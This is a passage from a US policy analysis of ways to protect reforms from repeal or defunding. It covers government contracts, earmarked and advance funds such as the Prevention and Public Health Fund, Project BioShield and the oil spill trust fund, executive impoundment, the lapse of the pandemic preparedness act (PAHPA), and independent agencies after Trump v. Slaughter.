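A legislature can also make repeal expensive or unpopular without forbidding it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment, as distinct from formal entrenchment, and question whether the law has good reason to restrict only the formal kind. Under most of these substitutes, a later majority can still undo the reform if it accepts the expense or unpopularity. Treaties can also make repeal harder for as long as a country stays in them.

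If a later legislature breaks a government contract, the other party can sue. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators lacked the money to pay off depositors at every failing savings bank, so they persuaded healthier institutions to take some over. In exchange, they promised that the buyers could count an accounting asset, called supervisory goodwill, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress stopped allowing this in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three institutions whose suits became United States v. Winstar. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

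The 1989 law stayed in force, so the contracts made the change costly but did not prevent it. Compensation came too late to save the businesses that had relied on the promise. Many federal purchasing contracts protect suppliers even less, because the government can cancel them for its own convenience and pay for work already done, but not for the profits the supplier expected.

Private investment can protect a reform without any formal promise, as the airlines' new route systems did after deregulation. But a government can make an investment worthless without changing the original law. In 1990 Congress created tradable allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, and power companies bought cleaner equipment and allowances for later use. Under the statute, an allowance was not a property right. After a court decision and new federal pollution rules changed what companies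 needed, the price of an allowance fell from more than $1,000 in 2005 to almost nothing by 2012.

Organised beneficiaries provide the same protection politically, through policy feedback. In 2017 hospitals, patients' groups and several governors campaigned against repeal of the Affordable Care Act because it had extended insurance to millions of people. *A Republic of Statutes*, by William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, applies a broader version of the idea to "superstatutes", landmark laws that grow out of successful social movements. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines their account of how these laws and the agencies that carry them out become entrenched.

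But beneficiaries defend what they receive, which may be only part of what a reform was meant to do. The health sector wanted to keep the act's insurance coverage, but AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) notes that the sector almost unanimously opposed the payment board. The act's cost controls therefore had hardly any defenders.

Parallel state laws can preserve a rule after Congress abandons it. The Affordable Care Act penalized people who went without health insurance, but in December 2017 Congress cut the penalty to zero, starting in 2019. Massachusetts already had its own requirement, dating from 2006, and New Jersey, California and Rhode Island adopted theirs after the federal change. Most states did not adopt one, so the rule survived only where it already had political support.

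Congress can also override state law where it has power to legislate. In May 2025 it passed resolutions revoking federal permission for California's stricter vehicle emission standards. President Trump signed them in June, and California sued. The resolutions also affected other states that had adopted the same standards.

Constitutional provisions are the only substitute that puts a rule beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and no amendment proposed since 1971 has been ratified. A reform with that much support would probably be in little danger of repeal. Even an amendment cannot guarantee enforcement. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks, but New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923 and left the work to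 an overstretched federal service. Illegal bars operated across New York City, although Prohibition stayed in the Constitution until 1933.

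## Money set aside in advance

Even if Congress never repeals the laws behind them, most preparedness programmes need supporters to win funding again every year. Since the 1980s Congress has tried several ways of providing the money earlier or for longer, but none prevents a later Congress from taking it back. In 2025 the executive also withheld or cancelled billions of dollars that Congress had already approved.

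### Who must act, and who can stop the money

| Design | Who must act for money to flow | Who can stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Congress, every year | Congress, by cutting the amount or leaving it out; the executive, by delaying until the money expires | Most programmes of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| Multi-year advance appropriation | Congress, once for the whole period | A later Congress, by cancelling or transferring what remains | Project BioShield |
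| Mandatory spending | Nobody in Congress, once the law is in force | Congress, by amending the law | Prevention and Public Health Fund |
| Trust fund with its own tax | Congress, whenever the tax reaches an end date, and sometimes to release the money | Congress, by letting the tax lapse or limiting withdrawals | Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund |

In all four designs an agency still has to sign the contracts or pay the grants. (Other reserves work differently. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out by formula, and the international Pandemic Fund relies on donors.)

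Congress sets CDC's budget each year, and the budget has changed little except after a disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) puts the agency's core budget at roughly $6.5 to $8 billion in every year from 2011 to 2021, before adjusting for inflation. It rose by 9% in 2022 and 11% in 2023, and has stayed at about $9.2 billion since. All budget years in this section are fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year.

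### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

Public health advocates had long wanted funding that did not depend on Congress's yearly vote, and in 2010 the Affordable Care Act provided it through the Prevention and Public Health Fund. A Senate committee had proposed $80 billion over ten years, but the final act provided $15 billion, starting at $500 million in 2010 and reaching $2 billion a year from 2015, with no end date. *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) lists both the amounts in the original act and what health agencies eventually received.

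| Fiscal year | Promised in 2010 ($ million) | After amendments ($ million) | Transferred to agencies ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2011 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| 2012 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 949 |
| 2014 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 928 |
| 2015 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 927 |
| 2016 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 932 |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 931 |
| 2018 | 2,000 | 900 | 841 |
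| 2019 | 2,000 | 900 | 844 |
| **Total** | **15,000** | **9,050** | **8,602** |

Over ten years the fund delivered 57% of what the act had promised. Of the $6.4 billion shortfall, $5.95 billion came from laws that reduced the yearly amounts. The other $450 million or so came from sequestration, a system of automatic cuts that Congress set up in 2011 to reduce the deficit.

Congress amended the fund five times between 2012 and 2023, mostly in the parts of bills that offset the cost of something else. Budget officials project mandatory spending years ahead, so a bill that cuts it shows savings that can pay for new spending. The 2012 cut helped pay to maintain Medicare's fees to doctors, and a 2016 cut helped pay for medical research. A programme funded by yearly appropriation has no guaranteed future income for another bill to use. The guaranteed funding that was supposed to protect the fund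 therefore made it useful to legislators with other priorities, including some who had nothing against public health.

The executive also used the money for other purposes. The act let the health secretary choose which prevention programmes to support, and in 2013 the secretary spent $454 million, almost half of that year's money, on enrolling people in the act's new insurance plans. The department argued that insured people get more preventive care, but both supporters and opponents of the fund objected. Without that sum, the ten-year total for prevention in the ordinary sense is about $8.15 billion, or 54% of the amount promised. Since 2014 Congress has decided which programmes receive the money through its yearly spending laws, so only the total is still automatic.

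Even the money that reached CDC may not have added much to its budget. The fund supplied between 7% and 13% of the agency's core budget from 2011 to 2023, but the Congressional Research Service found that, adjusted for inflation, this budget never rose above its 2010 level. Public health groups say that Congress used the fund to replace yearly appropriations. The trend alone doesn't prove this, because Congress might have cut those appropriations anyway. The 2026 budget makes their claim more convincing, because CDC received $212 million more from the fund than in 2025 and $232 million less from its yearly appropriation. The fund's contribution to chronic disease programmes rose from $241 million to $449 million, while their total funding fell by $1 million.

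The fund still exists, although opponents have been trying to repeal it since 2011. Under current law it will first reach $2 billion in 2030, fifteen years later than Congress promised. It has also gained defenders, including 111 health organizations that signed a letter in September 2023 opposing a further cut and noting that the fund provided more than a tenth of CDC's yearly budget. In its 2027 budget, the Trump administration proposes to eliminate the fund. That would take a new law, whereas a programme on yearly appropriations would end if Congress didn't renew its funding.

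### Project BioShield

After the attacks of 2001, the US government wanted vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Companies had little reason to develop them, since the government would be almost the only customer and might never buy. Project BioShield lets the health department sign a contract for a product that may still need years of development. The contract sets a quantity and a price, and most of the payment depends on delivery. To make the offer believable, Congress provided $5.593 billion at the outset to cover 2004 to 2013, in an account called the special reserve fund.

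Later Congresses took out $2.291 billion, or 41%, of the money set aside for Project BioShield, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. They cancelled $5 million in 2004 and $20 million in 2005, then transferred out $412 million in 2009, $609 million in 2010 and $415 million in each of the next three years.

Most of this money stayed close to its original purpose. About $1.8 billion went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006 to help companies develop products that were not yet ready for a BioShield purchase. Another $304 million went to basic research and $137 million to pandemic influenza. Since few products were ready to buy, spending more on development was reasonable. But it also let Congress put off finding new money for BARDA's work against these weapons until 2014.

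The department spent slowly, which left a large balance to draw on. Congress had planned for about $560 million of purchases a year, but the department averaged $330 million. Its first contract, an $879 million deal for a new anthrax vaccine, fell through in 2006 when the company missed a deadline.

When BioShield's ten-year advance ended, Congress moved the program to yearly appropriations. It authorized an average of $560 million a year for the next five years but provided only $255 million in 2014. Developers argued that a multi-year fund had made it easier to raise money from investors. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Defense Department and NASA manage complicated purchases with yearly appropriations. It also noted that the longer an advance lasts, the more likely a later Congress is to transfer some of it.

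BioShield filled part of the national stockpile. It bought 24 million doses of a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, but most had expired by the time mpox spread in the United States in 2022. Stockpiled doses have to be replaced, and a single advance only postpones the vote on paying for replacements. State and local health departments now face a similar problem. CDC is giving them most of the money in a $5 billion grant programme, funded largely by a 2021 COVID-19 relief law, to hire staff and modernize their data systems. The five-year grants end on 30 November 2027, after which there may be no money to pay the staff hired with them.

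### Two reserves for outbreaks

Congress created the Public Health Emergency Fund in 1983. The health secretary can use it for any public health emergency, or for a threat that may become one, but Congress put money into it only in 1987 and 1993. Officials last used it for a 1993 outbreak of hantavirus, a lung disease that people catch from rodents. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, gives its balance as about $57,000. A House bill introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic would have added $5 billion, and the health department asked for $50 million for 2024, but the fund received neither sum. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported a balance of $56,508.

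An empty reserve slowed the response to the Zika outbreak of 2016. Officials spent time checking whether they could legally use money that Congress had provided for Ebola. CDC could not find federal money for leaflets and other advice for pregnant women in Puerto Rico, and had to wait for private donations. Officials told GAO that preparing a request to Congress for emergency funds can take two to three months.

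In 2018 Congress set up a second reserve, the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, and this time it added money every year. It provided $50 million in 2019, $85 million in 2020, $10 million in 2021, $20 million in 2022, $35 million in 2023 and $25 million each year from 2024 to 2026. The money does not expire. CDC can use it once the health secretary declares an infectious disease emergency or finds that a serious one may be imminent.

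The secretary made such a finding for COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, nine days before declaring a public health emergency and six weeks before Congress passed its first emergency funding law. CDC used the reserve for airport screening, quarantine and laboratory testing. The reserve held about $105 million from regular appropriations after an earlier transfer out of $30 million, and CDC committed $104.4 million of it to the pandemic. Congress then added $600 million in two emergency laws.

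Those emergency laws supplied more than two-thirds of all the money the reserve has ever received. By May 2023, CDC had also committed $77 million to mpox and $29 million to Ebola. The balance in March 2026 was $541 million, enough for the first weeks of an outbreak but small compared with the $25 billion that CDC received directly for COVID-19. No tax or permanent appropriation refills the reserve, and Congress could cancel the balance in its next spending law. Still, unlike the older fund, the reserve had money available when the emergency came, because Congress had put it in beforehand.

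### The oil spill fund

Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986 but did not authorize its use at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The fund's tax began in January 1990, and the Oil Pollution Act later that year gave the fund its main spending powers and the balances of several older funds. Argus Media's report *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* (2019) incorrectly dates the fund to the aftermath of the 1989 Exxon Valdez disaster.

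Oil companies at first paid the fund 5 cents a barrel on crude oil and imported petroleum products, and 9 cents from 2017. The Coast Guard can draw up to $150 million a year without a new vote to clean up spills, compensate people who suffer losses and repair damage to nature. Congress votes each year on money for other oil spill work. To prevent one disaster from emptying the fund, the law limits spending on any single spill, originally to $1 billion and now to $1.5 billion. The government then bills whoever caused the spill, and the money it recovers goes back into the fund.

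Congress has repeatedly let the tax lapse:

- It expired at the end of 1994 and did not return until 2006, when the fund's balance reached a low of $485 million.
- It lapsed again at the end of 2017. Planetizen's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted* (2018) reported that it had been raising an average of $500 million a year. Congress restored it within months.
- It expired at the end of 2018 and returned in January 2020.
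- It expired again on 31 December 2025, and the IRS removed the 9 cents from the rate for 2026.

These lapses did not close the fund, because the government's power to spend from it has no end date. By the end of 2024 the balance had reached $9.6 billion. The fund earned $362 million in interest that year, and in recent years interest alone has exceeded what the government spends from it. A settlement over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill also brings in $76 million a year until 2031.

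The fund has never had to pay for a spill on the largest scale. BP and other companies paid about $67 billion for Deepwater Horizon themselves. If the responsible company had been unable to pay, the fund could have covered only a small part of that. Pandemic preparedness has no such arrangement, since a government can rarely make anyone pay for an outbreak. Identifying who should pay would be easier for AI, where a levy would fall on developers.

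### When states divert telephone fees

Even a fee with a single stated purpose can be spent on something else. US states and localities add a fee to telephone bills to pay for 911, the emergency number. A 2008 federal law requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to report every year on what happens to the money, as the FCC's *Annual Reports on the Collection and Use of 911 Fees* explains.

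In 2017 states and territories collected more than $2.9 billion in 911 fees and diverted almost $285 million, or 9.7%, to other uses, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Issues Annual Report on State 911 Fees* (2018). Six states and the US Virgin Islands diverted the money. In 2018 the diverted amount fell to nearly $198 million, or 7.6% of the more than $2.6 billion collected, according to Communications Daily's *State 911 Fee Report Shows Less Diversion, More Work to Do* (2019). New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and West Virginia diverted fees that year, as did at least one county in Nevada.

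All five states had appeared in the previous year's report, so publicity had not stopped them. A state legislature that sets a fee for one purpose can usually pass another law to spend the money on something else. Callers are unlikely to notice unless the service fails, but the diverted money helps balance the budget immediately. Even so, more than nine-tenths of the fees went to their intended purpose in both years, a far better record than the Prevention Fund's.

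### When the executive does not spend

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 because President Nixon had refused to spend money on sewage works and other programmes. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel approved spending must ask Congress, and may hold the money back for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the agency must make the money available. The president may also delay spending for limited reasons, such as keeping a reserve for contingencies, but not because he dislikes the programme.

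Congress can approve a cancellation of funding by a simple majority in both chambers because the act limits debate in the Senate. Spending bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so a party with 51 senators can later undo part of a deal that it needed the other party's votes to pass. In July 2025 Congress used this procedure to cancel about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid, at President Trump's request.

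Many yearly appropriations expire on 30 September, so if a president asks Congress in late August to cancel them, they can expire before the 45-day period ends. This is known as a pocket rescission, and GAO considers it illegal. Trump tried it in August 2025 with $4.9 billion of foreign aid. A federal judge ordered the administration to commit the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court let it keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The Court thought the 1974 act probably prevented the aid groups from suing in the way they had. It did not decide whether the president could lawfully withhold the money.

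If private groups cannot sue, enforcement depends largely on GAO. The act lets GAO sue the executive, but GAO did so only once in the law's first fifty years, in 1975. GAO's findings do not bind the executive. In August 2025 GAO concluded that the health department had illegally withheld research money at the National Institutes of Health.

Public health agencies have also lost money through cancelled grants. In March 2025 the federal health department ended about $11 billion of grants from the COVID-19 laws, saying the pandemic was over, although states were using some of the money for general disease surveillance. A group of states sued, and in May a judge blocked the cancellations in those states. By 13 May 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 444 terminated CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent. Ending a grant is not always impoundment, because the agency may award the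 money to someone else, but a health department that used the grant to hire staff loses the income either way.

Congress responded in its 2026 spending law by making the amounts for more than 160 individual CDC programmes binding. For years it had listed such amounts in a statement accompanying the law, and agencies normally followed the statement but did not have to. The new law also requires the health department to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties, and to tell the appropriations committees at least three days before ending a grant. That may give a committee time to object, but it does not give it a veto.

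Each funding design is vulnerable to a different kind of interference. Delay most threatens money that expires each year. Money without an expiry date can outlast a delay, but a later Congress may transfer it while it sits unspent, as happened with BioShield. Entitlements such as Social Security are safest from executive interference, because a pensioner can sue over a missing benefit. State health departments receive most of their federal money as grants, which are easier to cancel.

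### The case against earmarking

A large balance can mean that the government is collecting more than it needs. The oil spill fund earns more in interest than it spends, so companies can reasonably ask why they should resume paying the tax. Supporters reply that a very large spill could still exhaust the fund, and that a reserve for rare disasters should be full most of the time. This argument supports the oil and outbreak reserves better than it supports BioShield, whose balance built up partly because there was too little to buy.

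Earmarking also weakens the legislature's control. Congress might have good reason to move money from an old danger to a new one, and the yearly vote lets it do so. Under the original terms of the Prevention Fund, one official could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars to insurance enrolment, a use that elected members had never voted for. A narrow purpose reduces that risk but makes the money less useful in an unexpected emergency. The rapid response reserve covers only infectious diseases, so CDC could not use it after a hurricane or a nuclear accident.

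Legal definitions can also exempt companies from paying for risks they create. The oil spill fund can pay to clean up any kind of oil, but in 2011 the tax authorities decided that the tax that finances it did not apply to crude from oil sands. Companies shipping that crude had the fund's protection without paying the tax on it.

Some of these objections are weaker when only part of the money is automatic. The oil spill fund allows limited immediate spending on emergencies and leaves the rest to Congress's yearly vote, so a clean-up can start without waiting for Congress to meet, and Congress keeps most of its control.

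## Expiry dates and the lapse of the US pandemic preparedness act

PAHPA, the main US pandemic preparedness act, contains both authorizations of appropriations and legal powers. Congress can keep funding programs after their authorizations expire, but the legal powers stop on their end date. Congress last renewed the act in 2019. The next renewal was due in September 2023, and Congress had not passed it as of early December 2026. It has extended seven of the act's provisions for short periods, and these end on 31 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again.

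### What an end date is for

Legislators set end dates mainly to make a later Congress reconsider a law. As the date approaches, committees have a reason to hold hearings, ask what went wrong and change the text. The deadline also helps the programme's supporters get the attention of party leaders who would otherwise turn to more urgent bills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026), Congress has to trade off frequent review against stable funding and legal rules when it chooses a date.

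PAHPA's early history roughly followed this plan. Congress passed the act in 2006, after the attacks of 2001 and the hurricanes of 2005 had led it to reorganize emergency management. Assessments prompted by fear of bird flu had also found state and local health departments unprepared to detect a deadly outbreak quickly. The act put the Department of Health and Human Services in charge of the medical side of federal emergency response, under an assistant secretary whose office is now the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). It also created the drug development agency BARDA.

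The Congressional Research Service's report *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) describes how each renewal of the act drew on a recent outbreak. The 2013 renewal followed the H1N1 influenza pandemic, which mainly affected children, and added provisions for children's medical needs. The 2019 renewal followed Ebola and Zika and brought several CDC infectious disease programmes into the act.

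Congress renewed the act late both times. Most of the 2006 act's authorizations expired in September 2011, and the programmes went without a current authorization for about 18 months. Most of the 2013 act's authorizations expired in September 2018, and that gap lasted about nine months. Congress kept funding the programmes, and little seems to have gone wrong. Legislators may have learned from this that they could miss the date safely.

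### What blocked the renewal of 2023

After COVID-19, a third renewal seemed likely to pass easily, and committees in both chambers approved versions in July 2023. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote two narrow bills, one for CDC and one for ASPR, that would mostly have continued existing programmes for four years. The Senate health committee's bill also covered drug shortages, compensation for vaccine injuries and laboratory safety.

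The House committee split along party lines over drug shortages. Democrats wanted to give the FDA more power to deal with shortages and said the subject belonged in a preparedness law. The Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, insisted on handling it separately, and after the pandemic, many Republicans were unwilling to give the FDA any more authority.

Some Republicans on the right also opposed the bill. In August 2023 Chip Roy of Texas led a group from the House Freedom Caucus that urged Speaker Kevin McCarthy to keep the renewal off the floor. They wanted lower funding, a commission on vaccine liability and the release of certain COVID-19 data. Roy later said he was worried about the government's role in promoting vaccines. In Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics*, a lobbyist who supported renewal said House Republicans would not commit to anything, probably because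 they did not know how their members would vote. More than 100 organizations, led by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked congressional leaders to pass a five-year renewal before the end of the year, but Congress did not.

Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House health subcommittee, told Axios in January 2024 that the argument over drug shortages had lost the bill Democratic votes. He thought the bigger problem was finding another bill to attach it to. In December 2024 congressional leaders put a full renewal, drawn from the House and Senate versions, into a stopgap spending bill. They removed it, along with many other provisions, after members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the size and scope of the package. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, written for the association of state health officials,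 also blames the size of PAHPA itself, which covers so many programmes that more urgent business kept displacing it.

Congress had already acted on some lessons of COVID-19. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and gave a legal basis to some programmes that agencies had started during the emergency. It may have made the 2023 renewal seem less urgent. It also amended parts of PAHPA nine months before they were due to expire, so Congress did not have to wait for a law to expire before reviewing it.

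### What lapsed

Most of the provisions that expired in or before September 2023 were authorizations of appropriations. Congress went on funding several of the programmes concerned in 2024, including the main preparedness grants to state health departments and hospitals. The act's other expiring provisions do end on their dates, and in August 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed seven that will do so on 31 December:

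- The health secretary can directly appoint temporary staff to the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to places whose hospitals are overwhelmed, if it has too few people for a particular emergency.
- Companies developing vaccines, drugs and other emergency products can hold talks with the government, under written agreements, without breaking antitrust law.
- In a declared public health emergency, the secretary can let states, tribes and local health departments temporarily reassign certain staff to the response.
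- BARDA can withhold information from freedom-of-information requests if releasing it could compromise national security.
- A national committee advises on the needs of children in disasters.
- Another advises on the needs of older people.
- Another advises on the needs of people with disabilities.

BARDA, the disaster medical system and the national stockpile do not themselves end on that date, but public statements have often made the lapse sound larger than it is. Axios described the stopgap extensions of 2023 as covering the operations of BARDA, the assistant secretary and the disaster medical system. The sponsors of the 2026 bill say that "core" authorities expired in 2023.

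Losing the seven provisions would still matter in an emergency. Without the antitrust exemption, rival manufacturers could face lawsuits for discussing who should make what. Direct hiring is useful only when a disaster requires more staff than are available, and ordinary federal recruitment is poorly suited to that situation.

### Seven extensions in just over two years

Congress has kept these provisions alive by changing their end dates in spending laws.

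| Law passed | New end date | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | January 2024 | The full renewal had stalled in the House |
| January 2024 | 8 March 2024 | The parties still disagreed about drug shortages |
| March 2024 | 31 December 2024 | Congress gave itself most of a year to agree on a renewal |
| December 2024 | 31 March 2025 | Leaders dropped the full renewal from the bill |
| March 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Congress funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year |
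| November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | The provisions had already ended six weeks earlier |
| February 2026 | 31 December 2026 | The provisions had already ended four days earlier |

The six-week gap began with a government shutdown. In September 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a stopgap bill that would have moved each PAHPA expiry date to 21 November. The bill stalled in the Senate, mostly because of a dispute over health insurance subsidies, and the provisions expired with the fiscal year on 30 September. The House took up the final text on 12 November (Congressional Record, 2025). The next extension ran out on 30 January 2026, and the House did not complete the spending package that followed until 3 February (McDermott+, *Key takeaways*, 2026). Congress can backdate an extension, but backdating does not help an official who needs to hire nurses during the gap.

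These laws changed the expiry dates and postponed decisions about the substance. Officials and companies faced a new deadline about every five months on average, and Congress never completed the review that the original deadline was supposed to force.

The short expiry dates also produce odd results inside the agencies. In October 2026, ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) invited applications for the advisory committee on children and disasters by 22 November, less than six weeks before the committee's legal authority ends.

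### The bill of November 2026

In early 2026, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked interested groups for advice on a new renewal. They introduced the bill on 24 November as the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, a name that keeps the old act's initials. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) says that the bill would strengthen congressional oversight and secure the programmes that support health departments and hospitals, develop emergency drugs and vaccines, and maintain the stockpile. No further action had been reported by early December.

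If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks another short stopgap is likely. Its health policy adviser, Miranda Franco, expects Congress to do little on health before January beyond extending some expiring programmes, which would cost $8 billion to $16 billion even for a short period (Holland & Knight's *What to Watch in Health Policy After the Midterms* (2026)). Most of that money is for hospitals, clinics and doctors. The PAHPA provisions cost little by comparison, but they are usually included in the same package, so an eighth extension looks more likely than a full renewal.

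Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. In *Health Care Policy In A Divided Government* (2026), Mintz expects Frank Pallone and Bernie Sanders to chair the two committees that handle PAHPA. Sanders also chaired the Senate committee in 2023, when its bill included provisions on drug shortages, so a new bill may well cover them too. This time the House majority would be on his side, but the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

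### What the uncertainty cost

Almost everyone who works on preparedness says the lapse has caused harm, but they offer little evidence. Trahan's office says it created uncertainty for health agencies, companies and medical supply chains. Murphy reports similar complaints from a panel that included Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins center. At the same event, Andy Pickett, who runs emergency preparedness for Pennsylvania's health department, asked for flexible, sustained grants, and a biotechnology lobbyist said companies develop emergency products because they expect steady funding. None of these statements includes an example of a failed response, a cancelled contract or a sum of money that can be traced to the lapse.

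Some of the complaints are really about appropriations. The AHA, the main hospital association, asked Dunn and Trahan in February 2026 for more money for the Hospital Preparedness Program. GHTC (2026), a coalition that lobbies for global health research, wants Congress to authorize $775 million a year for BARDA's work on influenza and emerging diseases, which has depended mostly on emergency funding. A renewal could raise the authorized amounts, which supporters could cite when asking for money, but Congress would still have to vote for the money each year.

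Much of the work continued during the lapse. When Super Typhoon Sinlaku struck the Northern Mariana Islands in 2026, it flooded one of only two dialysis centres on Saipan, and then the hospital that took in the patients lost power. ASPR's regional coordinators helped the hospital get one of the island's few generators and have its power restored first. ASPR's *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026) reports that no patient died. In 2025, two years into the lapse, the coordinators had run cyclone exercises in Samoa and met Pacific health officials.

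ASPR uses the story to argue for renewal, saying that the legal authorities behind such coordination are at stake. But the assistant secretary's coordinating role is not among the seven provisions that end in December, so Saipan is better evidence that the programmes can work for a while without a current authorization. It is weaker evidence about the powers that do end, because the February 2026 extension was in force by then. No large pandemic struck during either gap, so nobody knows how much harm losing direct hiring or the antitrust exemption would have done during one.

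A less visible problem is that the law has not changed since the end of 2022. Congress has not settled whether drug shortages belong in preparedness policy, or how to compensate people injured by vaccines. In its 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed eliminating some ASPR programmes and moving others, and a 2025 executive order shifted more responsibility for disaster planning to the states. A full renewal would have been the natural time for Congress to accept or reject these changes.

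### Permanent powers, review dates and must-pass bills

Congress could make the seven provisions permanent. Direct hiring is the strongest candidate, since the secretary can use it only when there are too few staff for a specific emergency. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) asks Congress to consider direct-hire powers for the disaster medical system because they speed up recruitment. The antitrust exemption is better suited to an end date, since it lets competitors meet under government protection and a later Congress may want to know how they used it. The provision on advisory committees could reasonably be made permanent or given an end date.

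End dates are also awkward for programmes that depend on private investors. BARDA has a partnership with a non-profit organization that invests in new medical products like a venture capital fund, and GHTC credits the partnership with supporting at least eight products. The partnership's legal authority ends in September 2028, and GHTC wants Congress to remove the date so that the partnership can keep making progress. Developing a drug usually takes far longer than two years, so investors cannot be sure that the partnership will still exist when a product they back is ready.

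Congress can also keep the end date but move it later. The FirstNet Authority, which oversees a communications network for emergency services, closes in February 2027 unless Congress renews it. In February 2026 a House subcommittee voted unanimously for a bill by Dunn and Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, that would continue it until September 2037 and require reports to Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FirstNet Reauthorization Bill Passes House Committee Unanimously* (2026). An agency with ten years between renewals can sign longer contracts, and the reports would inform legislators before the next deadline.

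Another approach is to attach the renewal to a must-pass bill, one that leaders of both parties feel they cannot let fail. The usual example is the annual defence authorization, which Congress has enacted for 65 years in a row. But Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) notes that the 2027 version had stalled in the Senate by late October 2026. Spending bills carried all seven of PAHPA's extensions, but Congress dropped the full renewal from one in December 2024, and the 2025 government shutdown ended the powers for reasons unrelated to disease.

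PAHPA once had a reputation as a must-pass bill. GHTC urges Congress to take advantage of that by attaching two bills on antibiotic resistance to the next renewal. Every group with a related cause has the same incentive to attach its own proposals, and these additions make the bill larger and give it more opponents. This is roughly what happened with drug shortages.

The FDA's user fees have a more effective deadline. Drug companies pay these fees to fund the review of their products, and Congress has renewed the power to collect them every five years since 1992. The current fees expire in October 2027. If Congress let them lapse for long, the FDA would lose reviewers and companies would wait longer to sell their drugs, so both have good reason to reach an agreement in time. When PAHPA's authorizations expire, the grants keep arriving and few people outside the field notice. A missed deadline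 therefore does less damage, but Congress also has little reason to meet the next one.

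## Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress can also protect a reform by giving it to an agency whose leaders the president cannot easily replace. In theory, the agency keeps working even when a new administration opposes the reform or loses interest in it. Congress has set up dozens of these independent agencies since 1887. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the leaders of one of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for any reason, and its reasoning probably applies to most of the others. The leaders of the main US health agencies never had this protection, so recent dismissals there did not depend on the ruling. For preparedness, the decision mainly limits the kinds of agency Congress can create in the future.

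### How Congress insulates an agency

The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has the standard design of an independent agency. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) describes five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three from the same party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Under the FTC's founding law, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Lawyers call this for-cause removal protection.

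These rules support each other. Five seats with seven-year terms produce about three vacancies in a four-year presidency, so a new president normally has to wait for a majority. The party limit stops him from giving every seat to his own side, and removal protection stops him from creating vacancies early. Some agencies also have their own revenue. The Federal Reserve, for example, is funded by interest from the bonds it holds, so nobody can control it through a yearly budget.

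If the president can dismiss members at will, a fixed term only limits how long they can serve. The cap on how many seats one party can hold also weakens, because it doesn't reserve any for the other party. A president can dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty.

### Do insulated agencies last longer?

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, the political scientist David Lewis (2002) used the official *United States Government Manual* to list the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions. He found that 251 of the 426 had ended by the close of 1997, which is 59%, although the article gives 62%. The rate is far higher than the one for federal programmes, partly because Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, location and functions together, even when its work continued elsewhere. For instance, when Congress abolished the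 Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining duties.

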